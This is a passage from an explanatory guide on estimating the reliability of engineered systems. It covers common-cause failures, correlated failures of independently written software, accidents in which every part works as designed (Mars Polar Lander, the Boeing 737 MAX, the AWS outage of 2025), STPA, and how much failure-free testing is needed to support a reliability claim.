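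Many of the causes were mundane. Eleven shutdown valves did not close because they were designed to fail open, and the plant needed valves that fail closed. Six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed a test, apparently because they lacked lubrication, and failed again two years later. Hauge and colleagues found that many of the simultaneous failures in the records had gone unrecognized as such, which suggests that a plant's own count of shared failures may be too low.

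The field values are uncertain too. Among 54 failures of level transmitters (which measure the liquid level in a tank), 13 occurred in three shared events, of nine, two and two failures. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. A second formula treats each event as a failure of only two transmitters and gives 13%, while a third, which accounts for the size of each event and of the group, gives 18%. β varied even more between installations, from 5% to 40% for shutdown valves. Hauge and colleagues also counted simultaneous failures of valves that did not back each other up, which tends to make β too high.

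American reactors have much lower values of β. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) estimate them for the NRC from reactor records in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, β averages 1.1%, with a 90% range from 0.17% to 2.6%. The records for 2006 to 2020 contain only four shared events of this kind, against about 340 independent failures. The estimate depends on which pumps the analyst includes. For the pumps that supply emergency water to steam generators, β is 3.7%.

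Some of the difference from the Norwegian values may reflect the nuclear industry's longer effort to prevent shared failures. Across all types of equipment, Ma and Kvarfordt count about 33 shared events a year from 1997 to 2001 and about three a year from 2017 to 2020. But β is still about 15% for the clogging of traveling screens, which keep debris out of a plant's water intake. A mass of seaweed or ice is likely to reach neighboring screens at the same time.

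The table applies several of these values to the pump example. Most of them come from other kinds of equipment, so they indicate a range and are not alternative estimates for these pumps.

| Value of β | Where a similar value occurs | Probability of losing cooling | Multiple of original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent pumps | 1 in 9,000 | 1 |
| 1.1% | Motor-driven pumps in US reactors | 1 in 4,600 | 2 |
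| 3.7% | Emergency feedwater pumps in US reactors | 1 in 2,100 | 4 |
| 10% | Top of the IEC 61508 range | 1 in 900 | 10 |
| 15% | Transmitters on Norwegian installations | 1 in 630 | 14 |
| 40% | Shutdown valves at the worst Norwegian installation | 1 in 250 | 37 |

A β of 10% is therefore high for pumps in an American reactor but normal for equipment on an oil platform. Even a β of 1.1% doubles the original estimate. If an estimate makes no allowance for shared failures, a reviewer can be fairly sure that it is too low, at least in this respect.

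### The flooded generators at Fukushima

Values of β from ordinary operating records may not reflect rare disasters that disable everything at one site. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan from the electricity grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami 14 to 15 meters high reached the site. The owner had prepared for waves of about six meters. Seawater flooded the basements that held most of the generators, and it also flooded pumps that cooled the generators and switchgear that distributed their power.

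The site had 13 generators for its six reactors, and only one kept supplying power. Three were air-cooled and so did not depend on the seawater pumps. Two of these stood in a separate building, where the water did not reach their engines but flooded the switchgear in the basement. The third, on higher ground beside reactor 6, survived along with its switchgear, and operators used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 cool. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 had been running when the earthquake struck, and their cores melted after the operators lost the means to cool them.

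Backups that differ in some ways can still fail together, as the two stranded generators did. They had a different cooling system and building from the other generators, but their power still had to pass through equipment in a basement that could flood. A reviewer therefore has to check everything each backup needs, including its fuel, cooling, cables and controls, for anything that the same event could disable.

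Suppose that a reactor loses grid power once in 10 years and has two generators, each of which fails on 1 demand in 100. If they fail independently, the reactor loses all power once in 100,000 years. If a flood that cuts grid power and disables both generators comes once in 1,000 years, the true rate is about 100 times higher. A third generator in the same basement would make almost no difference.

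### Correlated failures in data storage

Data centers have far more failures to study than nuclear plants do. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford et al., 2010) examined a year of records from Google's data centers, where software keeps copies of the same data on different machines. About 37% of machine failures came in bursts, with at least two machines failing within two minutes of each other. Causes included power failures and software upgrades that restarted machines one after another. Most failures lasted less than 15 minutes, so they usually made data temporarily unavailable rather than destroying it. Ford and colleagues found that a model that ignored the bursts would typically overestimate availability by a factor of at least 100.

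Assuming that backups fail independently can make their combined downtime look over a thousand times shorter than it is. Suppose that each machine in a data center is unavailable 0.1% of the time and that every file is stored on three machines. If the machines fail independently, all three copies of a file are unavailable one billionth of the time, or about 0.03 seconds a year. If a power failure also stops the whole building for one minute a year, the actual downtime is about 1,900 times longer.

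Disks also tend to fail at similar times. In one of the computer clusters that Schroeder and Gibson studied, the chance of two drives failing within the same hour was about four times what the usual constant-rate model predicts. *An In-Depth Study of Correlated Failures in Production SSD-Based Data Centers* (Han et al., 2021) analyzed nearly a million solid-state drives at Alibaba and found that correlated failures were common among drives in the same machine or rack. These results support the usual practice of spreading copies across racks and buildings.

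Distance doesn't protect against a design fault, however. In November 2019, Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned customers that certain solid-state drives would fail permanently after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months, unless they updated the drives' software. Drives put into service on the same day would therefore fail at almost the same time, even in different cities. The likely cause is that the drives counted hours using a 16-bit signed integer, a common format for whole numbers that can't store a value above 32,767.

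### Ariane 5's identical backup

A software error destroyed the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, on June 4, 1996. The rocket had two units for measuring its position and motion, one running as a backup for the other, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the software in each unit tried to convert a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit signed integer, but the value was too large. The backup shut down first, and the main unit followed less than a tenth of a second later.

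The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly and never reached the limit. The calculation that failed was useful only before liftoff, but the software kept running it for about 40 seconds into the flight to meet an Ariane 4 requirement. When the main unit shut down, it sent diagnostic data that the flight computer treated as measurements. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke up.

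An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions found that the program's engineers had concentrated on random hardware failures. If a circuit breaks in one unit, it makes sense to shut that unit down and use the other. But a software fault is present in both units, and they receive nearly the same inputs, so β is close to 1 for these failures. A third identical unit would not have saved the rocket.

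### Experiments with separately written software

One possible remedy is to have separate teams write different versions of the program, as in Butler and Finelli's example. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

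Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million test cases. On average, a version failed in 700 cases, and six versions never failed. If the versions had failed independently at that average rate, two or more would have failed together in about 170 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight versions failed. At the 99% confidence level, Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

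The result started a long dispute. Critics, including researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had developed the multi-version method, objected to the way the students had produced the programs and argued that a more disciplined process would leave fewer shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not claimed that multiple versions were useless. The criticism is a fair reason not to apply the experiment's numbers to professional software. But it is not evidence that a better process makes failures independent, and anyone who multiplies the versions' failure probabilities needs that evidence.

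Butler and Finelli point out that researchers can study joint failures only in programs that fail often enough for some to occur during the experiment. Such experiments can therefore disprove independence for moderately reliable programs, but they cannot establish it for programs reliable enough to control an aircraft.

Later experiments had similar results. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) had programmers from four universities write 20 versions of an aerospace program, which also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, studied a much larger sample, including 36,123 programs that people had submitted to a programming website as answers to one problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability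 for Software-based Systems*, concluded from the experiments done by then that using several versions improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently.

### Why separate teams' programs fail together

Programmers who never communicate can still make the same mistake, for instance because they all misread an ambiguous sentence in the specification. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that even if teams don't influence each other, their programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, as long as some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

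For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on it. This is the input's difficulty. If two teams work separately, their failures on that particular input are independent, so the probability that both versions fail on it is θ(x)². To get the probability of a joint failure in use, the analyst averages θ(x)² over the inputs in the operational profile. With E for the average and Var for the variance,

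P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step follows from the definition of variance. E[θ] is the failure probability of an average version, so an analyst who assumed independence would calculate (E[θ])². The variance of difficulty is the error in that calculation. Because a variance is never negative, separately written versions fail together at least as often as the analyst would calculate, and exactly as often only if every input is equally difficult.

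Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that a version has a 10% chance of failing on each hard input, and that no version fails on the others. An average version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs. Independence would give a joint failure probability of 0.001², or 1 in a million. The true figure is

P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. Littlewood and Strigini explain the effect in words: if one version fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so the other version is more likely to fail as well. In this example, learning that one version has failed raises the other's failure probability from 0.1% to 10%.

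The second version is still useful because it reduces the failure probability by a factor of 10, though the factor would be 1,000 if the versions failed independently. These figures apply to a system that is safe if either version works. If three versions vote and the majority decides, the system fails on 0.028% of inputs, a rate only 3.6 times lower than that of a single version.

In this simple model, the size of the error depends only on how rare the hard inputs are. If they made up 0.1% of inputs instead of 1%, joint failures would be 1,000 times more frequent than independence predicts. The formula gives an average over all the pairs of versions that teams might write, so a particular pair might have no faults in common, but an analyst who has only seen the versions fail separately can't be sure of that.

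### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, pointed out that this need not be true if the teams must use different methods. Let θ_A and θ_B be the difficulty of an input for teams using methods A and B. Then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

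The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard with both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens when the inputs that are hard with method A tend to be easy with method B. The versions then fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the earlier example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each method, but not necessarily the same 1%. If the two sets don't overlap, the versions never fail together. If half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, the joint failure probability is 0.005 × 0.1², or 1 in 20,000, which is still 50 times what it would be if the versions failed independently. To do as well as independent versions, the methods can share at most 1% of their hard inputs.

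It is difficult to know whether two methods differ that much. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson examined the faults in the 27 student programs and concluded that minor changes, such as using different programming languages, would not have done much to prevent joint failures. Some inputs are hard because of the problem itself, which is the same in any language. Littlewood and Strigini add that even if earlier projects achieved low dependence between versions, the next project may not.

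Backups that differ more in method are more promising. At Sizewell B, engineers backed up the software-based protection system with a second one that uses hard-wired circuits and no software, so a programming error cannot disable both. The two could still fail together if engineers designed both to meet the same mistaken requirement.

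## Looking for accidents in which every part works as designed

A mistaken requirement can cause an accident however many backups a system has, because each backup does exactly what the requirement specifies. A fault tree built from a parts list can also miss the mistake, because it includes only the ways parts can break. The tree omits any accident that can happen while every part meets its specification, so the calculation in effect gives that accident a probability of zero.

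A fault tree can include an accident in which every part works as designed, provided an analyst thinks of it. But the analyst also needs a probability for that branch, and records of broken parts don't provide one.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on December 3, 1999, and controllers never heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a review board. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the landing engines probably shut down too early. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, but it had "little doubt" about this one.

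Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software shut them down as soon as any one leg signaled contact. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 meters, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The jolt usually made the sensors give a false signal that typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds.

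The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. It stored that result and never cleared it. At 40 meters, it checked for sensors that were stuck on. It would have found none, because the false signals had ended about a minute earlier. It would then have acted on the stored result and stopped the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 meters per second (50 miles per hour).

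No part had to break for this to happen. The sensors behaved as they normally did when the legs unfolded, and the program met its specification, but the specification was wrong. A requirement for the whole lander barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was just above the surface. This was meant to guard against false signals, but the requirement did not mention them, and the engineers who wrote the software specification left that requirement out. They kept another requirement, based on trouble with earlier missions, to start reading the sensors early so that the processor's workload stayed constant.

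After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander in a chamber that imitated conditions on Mars. According to JPL, the false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always spans two readings, so the engines would have stopped early both times. Having three sensors protected the lander against a sensor that missed the touchdown, but it also made an early shutdown more likely, because a long enough false signal from any one leg could stop the engines. If each leg independently had a 50% chance of producing such a signal, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

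Engineers had several chances to find the problem. A test in June 1997 showed the false signals, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the software review two weeks later. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but a mistake in the wiring drawing kept the sensors' signals from reaching the software. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check it, but did not unfold the legs again.

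The last opportunity to find the fault came after NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, when a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts drew a fault tree for the landing. The tree included a premature touchdown signal. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the software's design and testing, and the experts had no further concerns. They had listed the right failure mode but judged it by a description of what the software was meant to do. Engineers found the fault only after the lander was lost, when someone testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go and saw the engines stop anyway. They fixed it by adding one line of code.

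### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after Three Mile Island, that some systems are bound to have accidents that nobody foresees. He classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly they are coupled. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and operators can't see or quickly understand, often because the parts share equipment or stand close together. A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, and nobody can pause the process to think.

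A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely harms another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow put nuclear plants high on both scales. In such a system, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

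Perrow also thought that no organization could manage such a system well. Operators need freedom to improvise when they face unexpected interactions, but tight coupling requires fast, rehearsed responses under central control.

Perrow argues that backups and safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts and connections. The partial melting at the Fermi 1 reactor in 1966 is an example. Late in the project, its designers had added zirconium plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel as an extra safeguard. Plates came loose and blocked the flow of coolant to some of the fuel.

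#### The high-reliability school and Sagan's test

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organizations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Leaders made safety a high priority, crews trained constantly, and people checked each other's work. Who had authority also depended on the situation. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but a junior sailor who sees a danger on the flight deck can stop a landing. If that is typical, an organization can combine central control with local decision-making, which Perrow thought impossible.

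The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, though he had expected the record to favor the Berkeley researchers because no weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer stopped them before takeoff.

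Another of Sagan's cases supports Perrow's claim about backups. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so the crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack. In January 1968, a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, or if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the accident could have looked like the attack the crew was there to confirm.

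Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. But near misses are ambiguous evidence, because a supporter of the Berkeley view can count each one as an error that the organization caught. La Porte and Rochlin also replied that they had never claimed to know how to prevent every accident. Perrow's theory is weak in another way: it gives no accident rate, so a complex plant that runs safely for 30 years doesn't contradict it. Perrow also accepted that many famous accidents, including Challenger, had more ordinary causes.

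Researchers could get better evidence by rating many plants for complexity and coupling before looking at their accidents. Perrow would expect complex, tightly coupled plants to have more accidents even when they are well run, while the Berkeley researchers would expect good management to make a large difference among plants of the same design. To test the claim about backups, researchers would need to count both the accidents that backups prevent and those they cause. Frederick Wolf tried part of this with American oil refineries in 2001 and found more chemical releases at the more complex ones, although a complex refinery also has more equipment that can leak.

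Some industrial records support the Berkeley view. Shared failures at American reactors became much rarer over two decades, while the plants' basic designs hardly changed. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) suggests that data center outages per site have declined for five years in a row, even as systems have become more complex and interdependent. The improvement has slowed, however. Both records consist mostly of frequent, modest failures, so they are weak evidence about the rare disasters that concerned Perrow.

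### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed a method for finding such interactions before they cause harm. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a whole organization, should keep the system within safe limits. An accident happens when the controller gives a harmful command or fails to give a necessary one.

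A controller acts on its model of the system's current state, which Leveson calls a process model. If that model is wrong, the controller can give a disastrous command while working as designed. The process model in Mars Polar Lander's software indicated that the lander was on the ground when it was still 40 meters up.

Leveson's method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which her handbook with John Thomas (2018) divides into four steps. To illustrate them with the pump example, suppose that the control system starts both pumps when a temperature sensor reads too high and stops them when the reading falls. Each motor also has a protective relay that prevents overheating by blocking restarts for 20 minutes after three starts in quick succession.

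The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is damage to the plant, and the hazard is that the plant stays too hot. The resulting safety constraint is that cooling water must flow whenever the plant is too hot.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Operators can override the control system, which commands the pumps, and the sensor sends information back. The relays also belong in the diagram because they can keep the pumps from starting. The diagram shows commands and the information they depend on, unlike a fault tree, which shows how failures combine.

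In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe.

| How the command could be unsafe | Start command | Stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The plant is hot and the pumps stay off | The pumps keep running with a blocked intake and damage themselves |
| Given when it causes harm | The pumps start while a technician is repairing them | The pumps stop while the plant is still hot |
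| Wrong time or order | The pumps start after the plant has overheated | The pumps stop just after starting and soon have to restart |
| Wrong duration | The signal ends before the motors are running | The signal continues and blocks the next start |

The analyst finally asks how each unsafe command could happen and how the pumps might fail to carry out a safe one. Suppose the designers put the temperature sensor in a pipe just beyond the pumps, where the water cools first. After a minute the reading falls, and the control system stops the pumps while the rest of the plant is still hot. The pipe warms up again, and the cycle repeats. After the third start and stop, the relays block both motors for 20 minutes, and the plant overheats.

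In this scenario, the sensor reads the temperature of its pipe correctly, the control system follows its instructions, and the relays protect the motors. Both pumps work, so their failure rate of 1 in 100 is irrelevant to the accident. The designers could prevent it by moving the sensor, setting a minimum running time or letting an emergency signal override the relays.

STPA does not produce a probability. It also depends on the analyst's imagination, especially in the last step, and on a diagram that includes every important connection. An analyst who left the relays out of the diagram would probably miss the lockout.

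#### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson reports a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute in which experts applied several methods to the design of a nuclear plant system. Only STPA identified an accident that had happened with that design. The analysts did not know about the accident, which avoided the hindsight that affects many such studies. But the comparison used only one accident, so the analysts' skill may have mattered as much as the method.

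Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran a controlled experiment in which 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and collision avoidance. They found more kinds of software safety requirements with STPA, but it took longer. The students were beginners, and finding more requirements doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents.

When Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared FMEA and STPA on a car's forward collision avoidance system, the two methods gave similar results. FMEA can evidently find interaction problems if the analysts look beyond single parts. The comparison covered only one system, so it can't show whether that is usual.

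In *Comparing capability of scenario hazard identification methods*, Seligmann, Zhao and colleagues propose a numerical measure of how much interactions between people, equipment and procedures contribute to the accident scenarios that a method finds. They tried it on the results of analysing a heat exchanger's start-up with FMEA, STPA and a third method. They present this as an illustration and call for further experiments to validate the measure. A method with a high score does not necessarily find more of the accidents that will occur, because many accidents still begin with a broken part.

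These studies are a good reason to use STPA alongside an older method. They don't measure what share of accidents STPA catches, so an analyst can't lower a risk estimate by a set factor for having used it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. Something did fail in both accidents, since each began with a false reading from a sensor. But the software responded to that reading as Boeing had designed it to, by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots to counteract this.

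Boeing added the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. A high reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS, which then adjusted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. If the pilots countered this with their trim switches while the reading stayed high, MCAS adjusted the tail again five seconds later.

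Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", a category for failures that reduce control or add to the crew's work. Two categories are worse, "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Under the usual guidance for airliners, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. The assumption that pilots would recover could raise the permitted failure rate by a factor of up to 10,000.

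NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions behind the rating, all consistent with FAA guidance. The first was that pilots would readily recognize the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way. The others were that they would need no exceptional skill or strength, that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and that they would follow the procedures they had memorized.

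Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, moving the tail as MCAS would but not simulating the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. In the accidents, that reading also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator saw the nose drop and felt the controls grow heavy, but got none of these warnings. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, repeated the simulator evaluation and kept the same rating.

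Investigators know of three crews who faced this combination. The day before the Indonesian aircraft crashed, its crew switched off the electric control of the tail and flew on safely by hand. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric control too, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. Judging by the flight data, someone later turned the control back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

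With two failures in three attempts, the 90% confidence interval for the true failure probability runs from 14% to 98%. The sample may also be biased, because investigators examined the first of these flights only after the aircraft crashed on the next one. Other crews may have handled similar faults without attracting attention. But even a 14% failure probability would be much too high to justify the rating.

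These assumptions were in writing, unlike the hidden assumption about short circuits in the 787 battery, and reviewers could have questioned them. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure. A simulator test should therefore start with the fault itself, so that pilots see all its effects.

### Software that fails while recovering from errors

Large computing systems contain so many machines that some are always failing, and their designers plan for this. Serious outages often result from a mistake in the planned response. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines. It classed 48 as catastrophic because all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of these, the software detected an error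 that need not have been serious and then mishandled it. Mishandled errors played a part in only 25% of the other failures.

Some of the mistakes were simple. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the program ignored the error or only recorded it in a log. One programmer had left a "TODO" note instead of code to handle the error, and the omission eventually took down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

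Other failures were much harder to foresee. In one system, a computer with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. The central server accepted the reports without checking the stored copies and marked good data as permanently lost, so no one could read it.

Yuan and colleagues estimate that simple tests of error-handling code would have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. Such tests need few machines, since three were enough to reproduce 98% of all failures in the sample. Given the 92% figure, a reviewer should ask whether anyone has deliberately triggered each error and watched what happened. The figure is not a failure rate for error handling, because the researchers did not count the errors the software handled correctly.

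Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, studied 597 outages of 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015 to find out why services with so many backups still went down. A backup helps only if the system detects the failure and switches over correctly, and if the backup itself works. They found outages caused by a fault at each of these stages. One service monitored surges in reads and writes but not in logins, and a surge in logins overloaded it. Another switched to a data center whose caches were empty, so requests flooded the main database.

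Even a perfect backup can add less reliability than it seems to, because the system must first detect the failure and switch to the backup. If detection fails once in 100 times and switching fails once in 100, the backup will fail to take over about once in every 50 times it is needed. A second backup that depends on the same detector and switch would not improve this.

The causes are less certain than the examples, because Gunawi and colleagues relied on news reports and companies' public accounts and found no stated cause for 355 of the outages. Among the rest, the most common causes were upgrades, network failures and software bugs, with 51 to 54 cases each. Some outages had several causes, and the sample omits any that nobody reported publicly.

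#### Recovery that prolongs an outage

A system can also stay down after the original problem is gone, which engineers call a metastable failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a service that can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. A brief slowdown makes requests time out, and users' software sends them again. The service now receives 560 requests a second, more than it can answer in time, so the retries continue. If every request is sent twice, new traffic must fall below 150 requests a second before the service can catch up.

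At its normal load of 280, this service can be working or stuck, depending on what happened earlier. A fault tree that gives each machine a fixed failure rate cannot represent this dependence. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare in general but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, they account for at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade.

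AI agent software, which lets a language model carry out long tasks, has similar trouble. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) collected 128 public reports of recovery features being used in such software. The features rescued the task in 19 cases, partly rescued it in 54 and failed in 45. The other 10 were unclear. Features that resume a task from a saved point fully succeeded in only 1 of 27 reports. Users seldom report a recovery that goes smoothly, so the true success rates are probably higher.

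### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, an AWS outage in Northern Virginia disrupted many internet services for about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how redundant automation caused it. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database. They reach it by looking up its network address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory.

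One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for these directory entries. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans. The copies ran independently in separate locations so that updates could continue if one failed.

Shortly before midnight, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached the main DynamoDB entry, that check was out of date. A second Enactor had already applied a much newer plan and was starting to delete old ones. The slow Enactor replaced the newer plan with its own old one, and the second Enactor then deleted that old plan, which removed every address from the entry. No Enactor could repair the resulting state, so engineers had to restore the entry by hand.

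They finished at 2:25 a.m., after two hours and 37 minutes, but that was less than a fifth of the outage. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its "leases" on many of them, and it could not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. It now tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired before it could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which recovered its leases by 5:28 a.m.

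The backlog then delayed network settings for new virtual machines. Automatic health checks registered the delay as a fault and removed working equipment from service. Engineers restored the lost capacity at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removals.

The outage supports part of Perrow's argument about redundancy, since a single Enactor would have had no other copy to conflict with. But if that single Enactor had failed, all updates would have stopped, and AWS does not report how many outages the extra copies had prevented. The case therefore shows that redundancy can cause an outage, but not that AWS would have been better off without it. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the conflict, and began building tests of how the server manager recovers.

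### What to ask for instead of a number

In the pump example, nobody can defend a figure for the probability of this kind of accident. With the blocked intake and a 10% share of common-cause failures, the probability of losing cooling was 0.0016, or about 1 in 630. That total rises to 0.0026, or about 1 in 390, if the conditions for the restart lockout arise on 1 demand in 1,000, but it hardly changes if they arise on 1 in a million. Testing the pumps, relays and sensor separately can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because every part would pass.

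Once someone has found the lockout, removing it makes more sense than estimating its probability. The remaining risk comes from interactions that nobody has found, and neither STPA nor a parts list supplies a probability for those. If an analyst adds a term such as 0.0001 to the tree for "unexpected interactions", a reviewer should ask where the number came from. If the analyst can't say, they should delete the term and state that the estimate excludes such accidents.

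The reviewer can ask for other evidence, such as an analysis of every command in the system, including those from protective devices such as the relays, with the design change or test that deals with each unsafe case. A convincing test of the pumps would involve heating the real plant, or a realistic copy, and leaving the control system connected for several hours. Starting each pump once on a bench would not reveal the lockout.

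If the estimate assumes operators will restart a pump by hand, the plant should test whether they can do so with the original fault and all the alarms it would cause. The reviewer should also ask whether anyone has restarted the plant's cooling after a complete loss, since Amazon's engineers had to work out a similar recovery during the outage.

A reviewer can also search the test records for results that surprised someone, and check whether the people who wrote the control software heard about them. If engineers ran a test with a wiring mistake, or before a later design change, there should be a record of a repeat test.

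## Working out what testing can show

Tests aimed at known weaknesses can reveal only problems that someone has thought to look for. Engineers can also run the complete system many times under realistic conditions and count how often it fails. This doesn't require them to list failure modes, know the failure rates of parts or assume that backups fail independently, but it can take an impractical number of trials.

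### Tests without a failure

The best possible result is that the system never fails. Suppose it fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the other demands. Its chance of getting through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, an engineer chooses n so that a system as bad as p would pass only 5% of the time:

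e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = 2.996/p ≈ 3/p

By the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, it takes about 4,600. The rule also works for hours of continuous operation. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates requirements of up to 300 million hours for a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

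In the pump example, technicians would need to see about 27,000 demands without a failure to support the original estimate of 1 in 9,000. If they tested the whole cooling system once a week, this would take about 519 years.

Testing can refute an optimistic estimate much sooner. With the blocked intake and shared pump failures included, the probability of losing cooling was about 1 in 630. If that is right, weekly tests have an even chance of producing a failure within eight and a half years, compared with about a 5% chance if the original estimate is right.

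A system can also meet its target and still fail the test. If its true failure probability is exactly 1 in 1,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 demands without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its failure probability must be about 28 times lower than the target.

### What to require after a failure

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a reactor protection system with a target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands. To show with 99% confidence that it met this target, the system had to handle 4,603 simulated demands without failing. The plant's owner and the regulator had to decide what to require if the system failed partway through the test and programmers fixed the fault.

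Repeating the same test after a failure is less cautious than it looks, because it disregards the failure as well as the demands the system handled before it. Even if the fixes achieved nothing, a system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 would pass about one attempt in 100, so with enough attempts it would pass.

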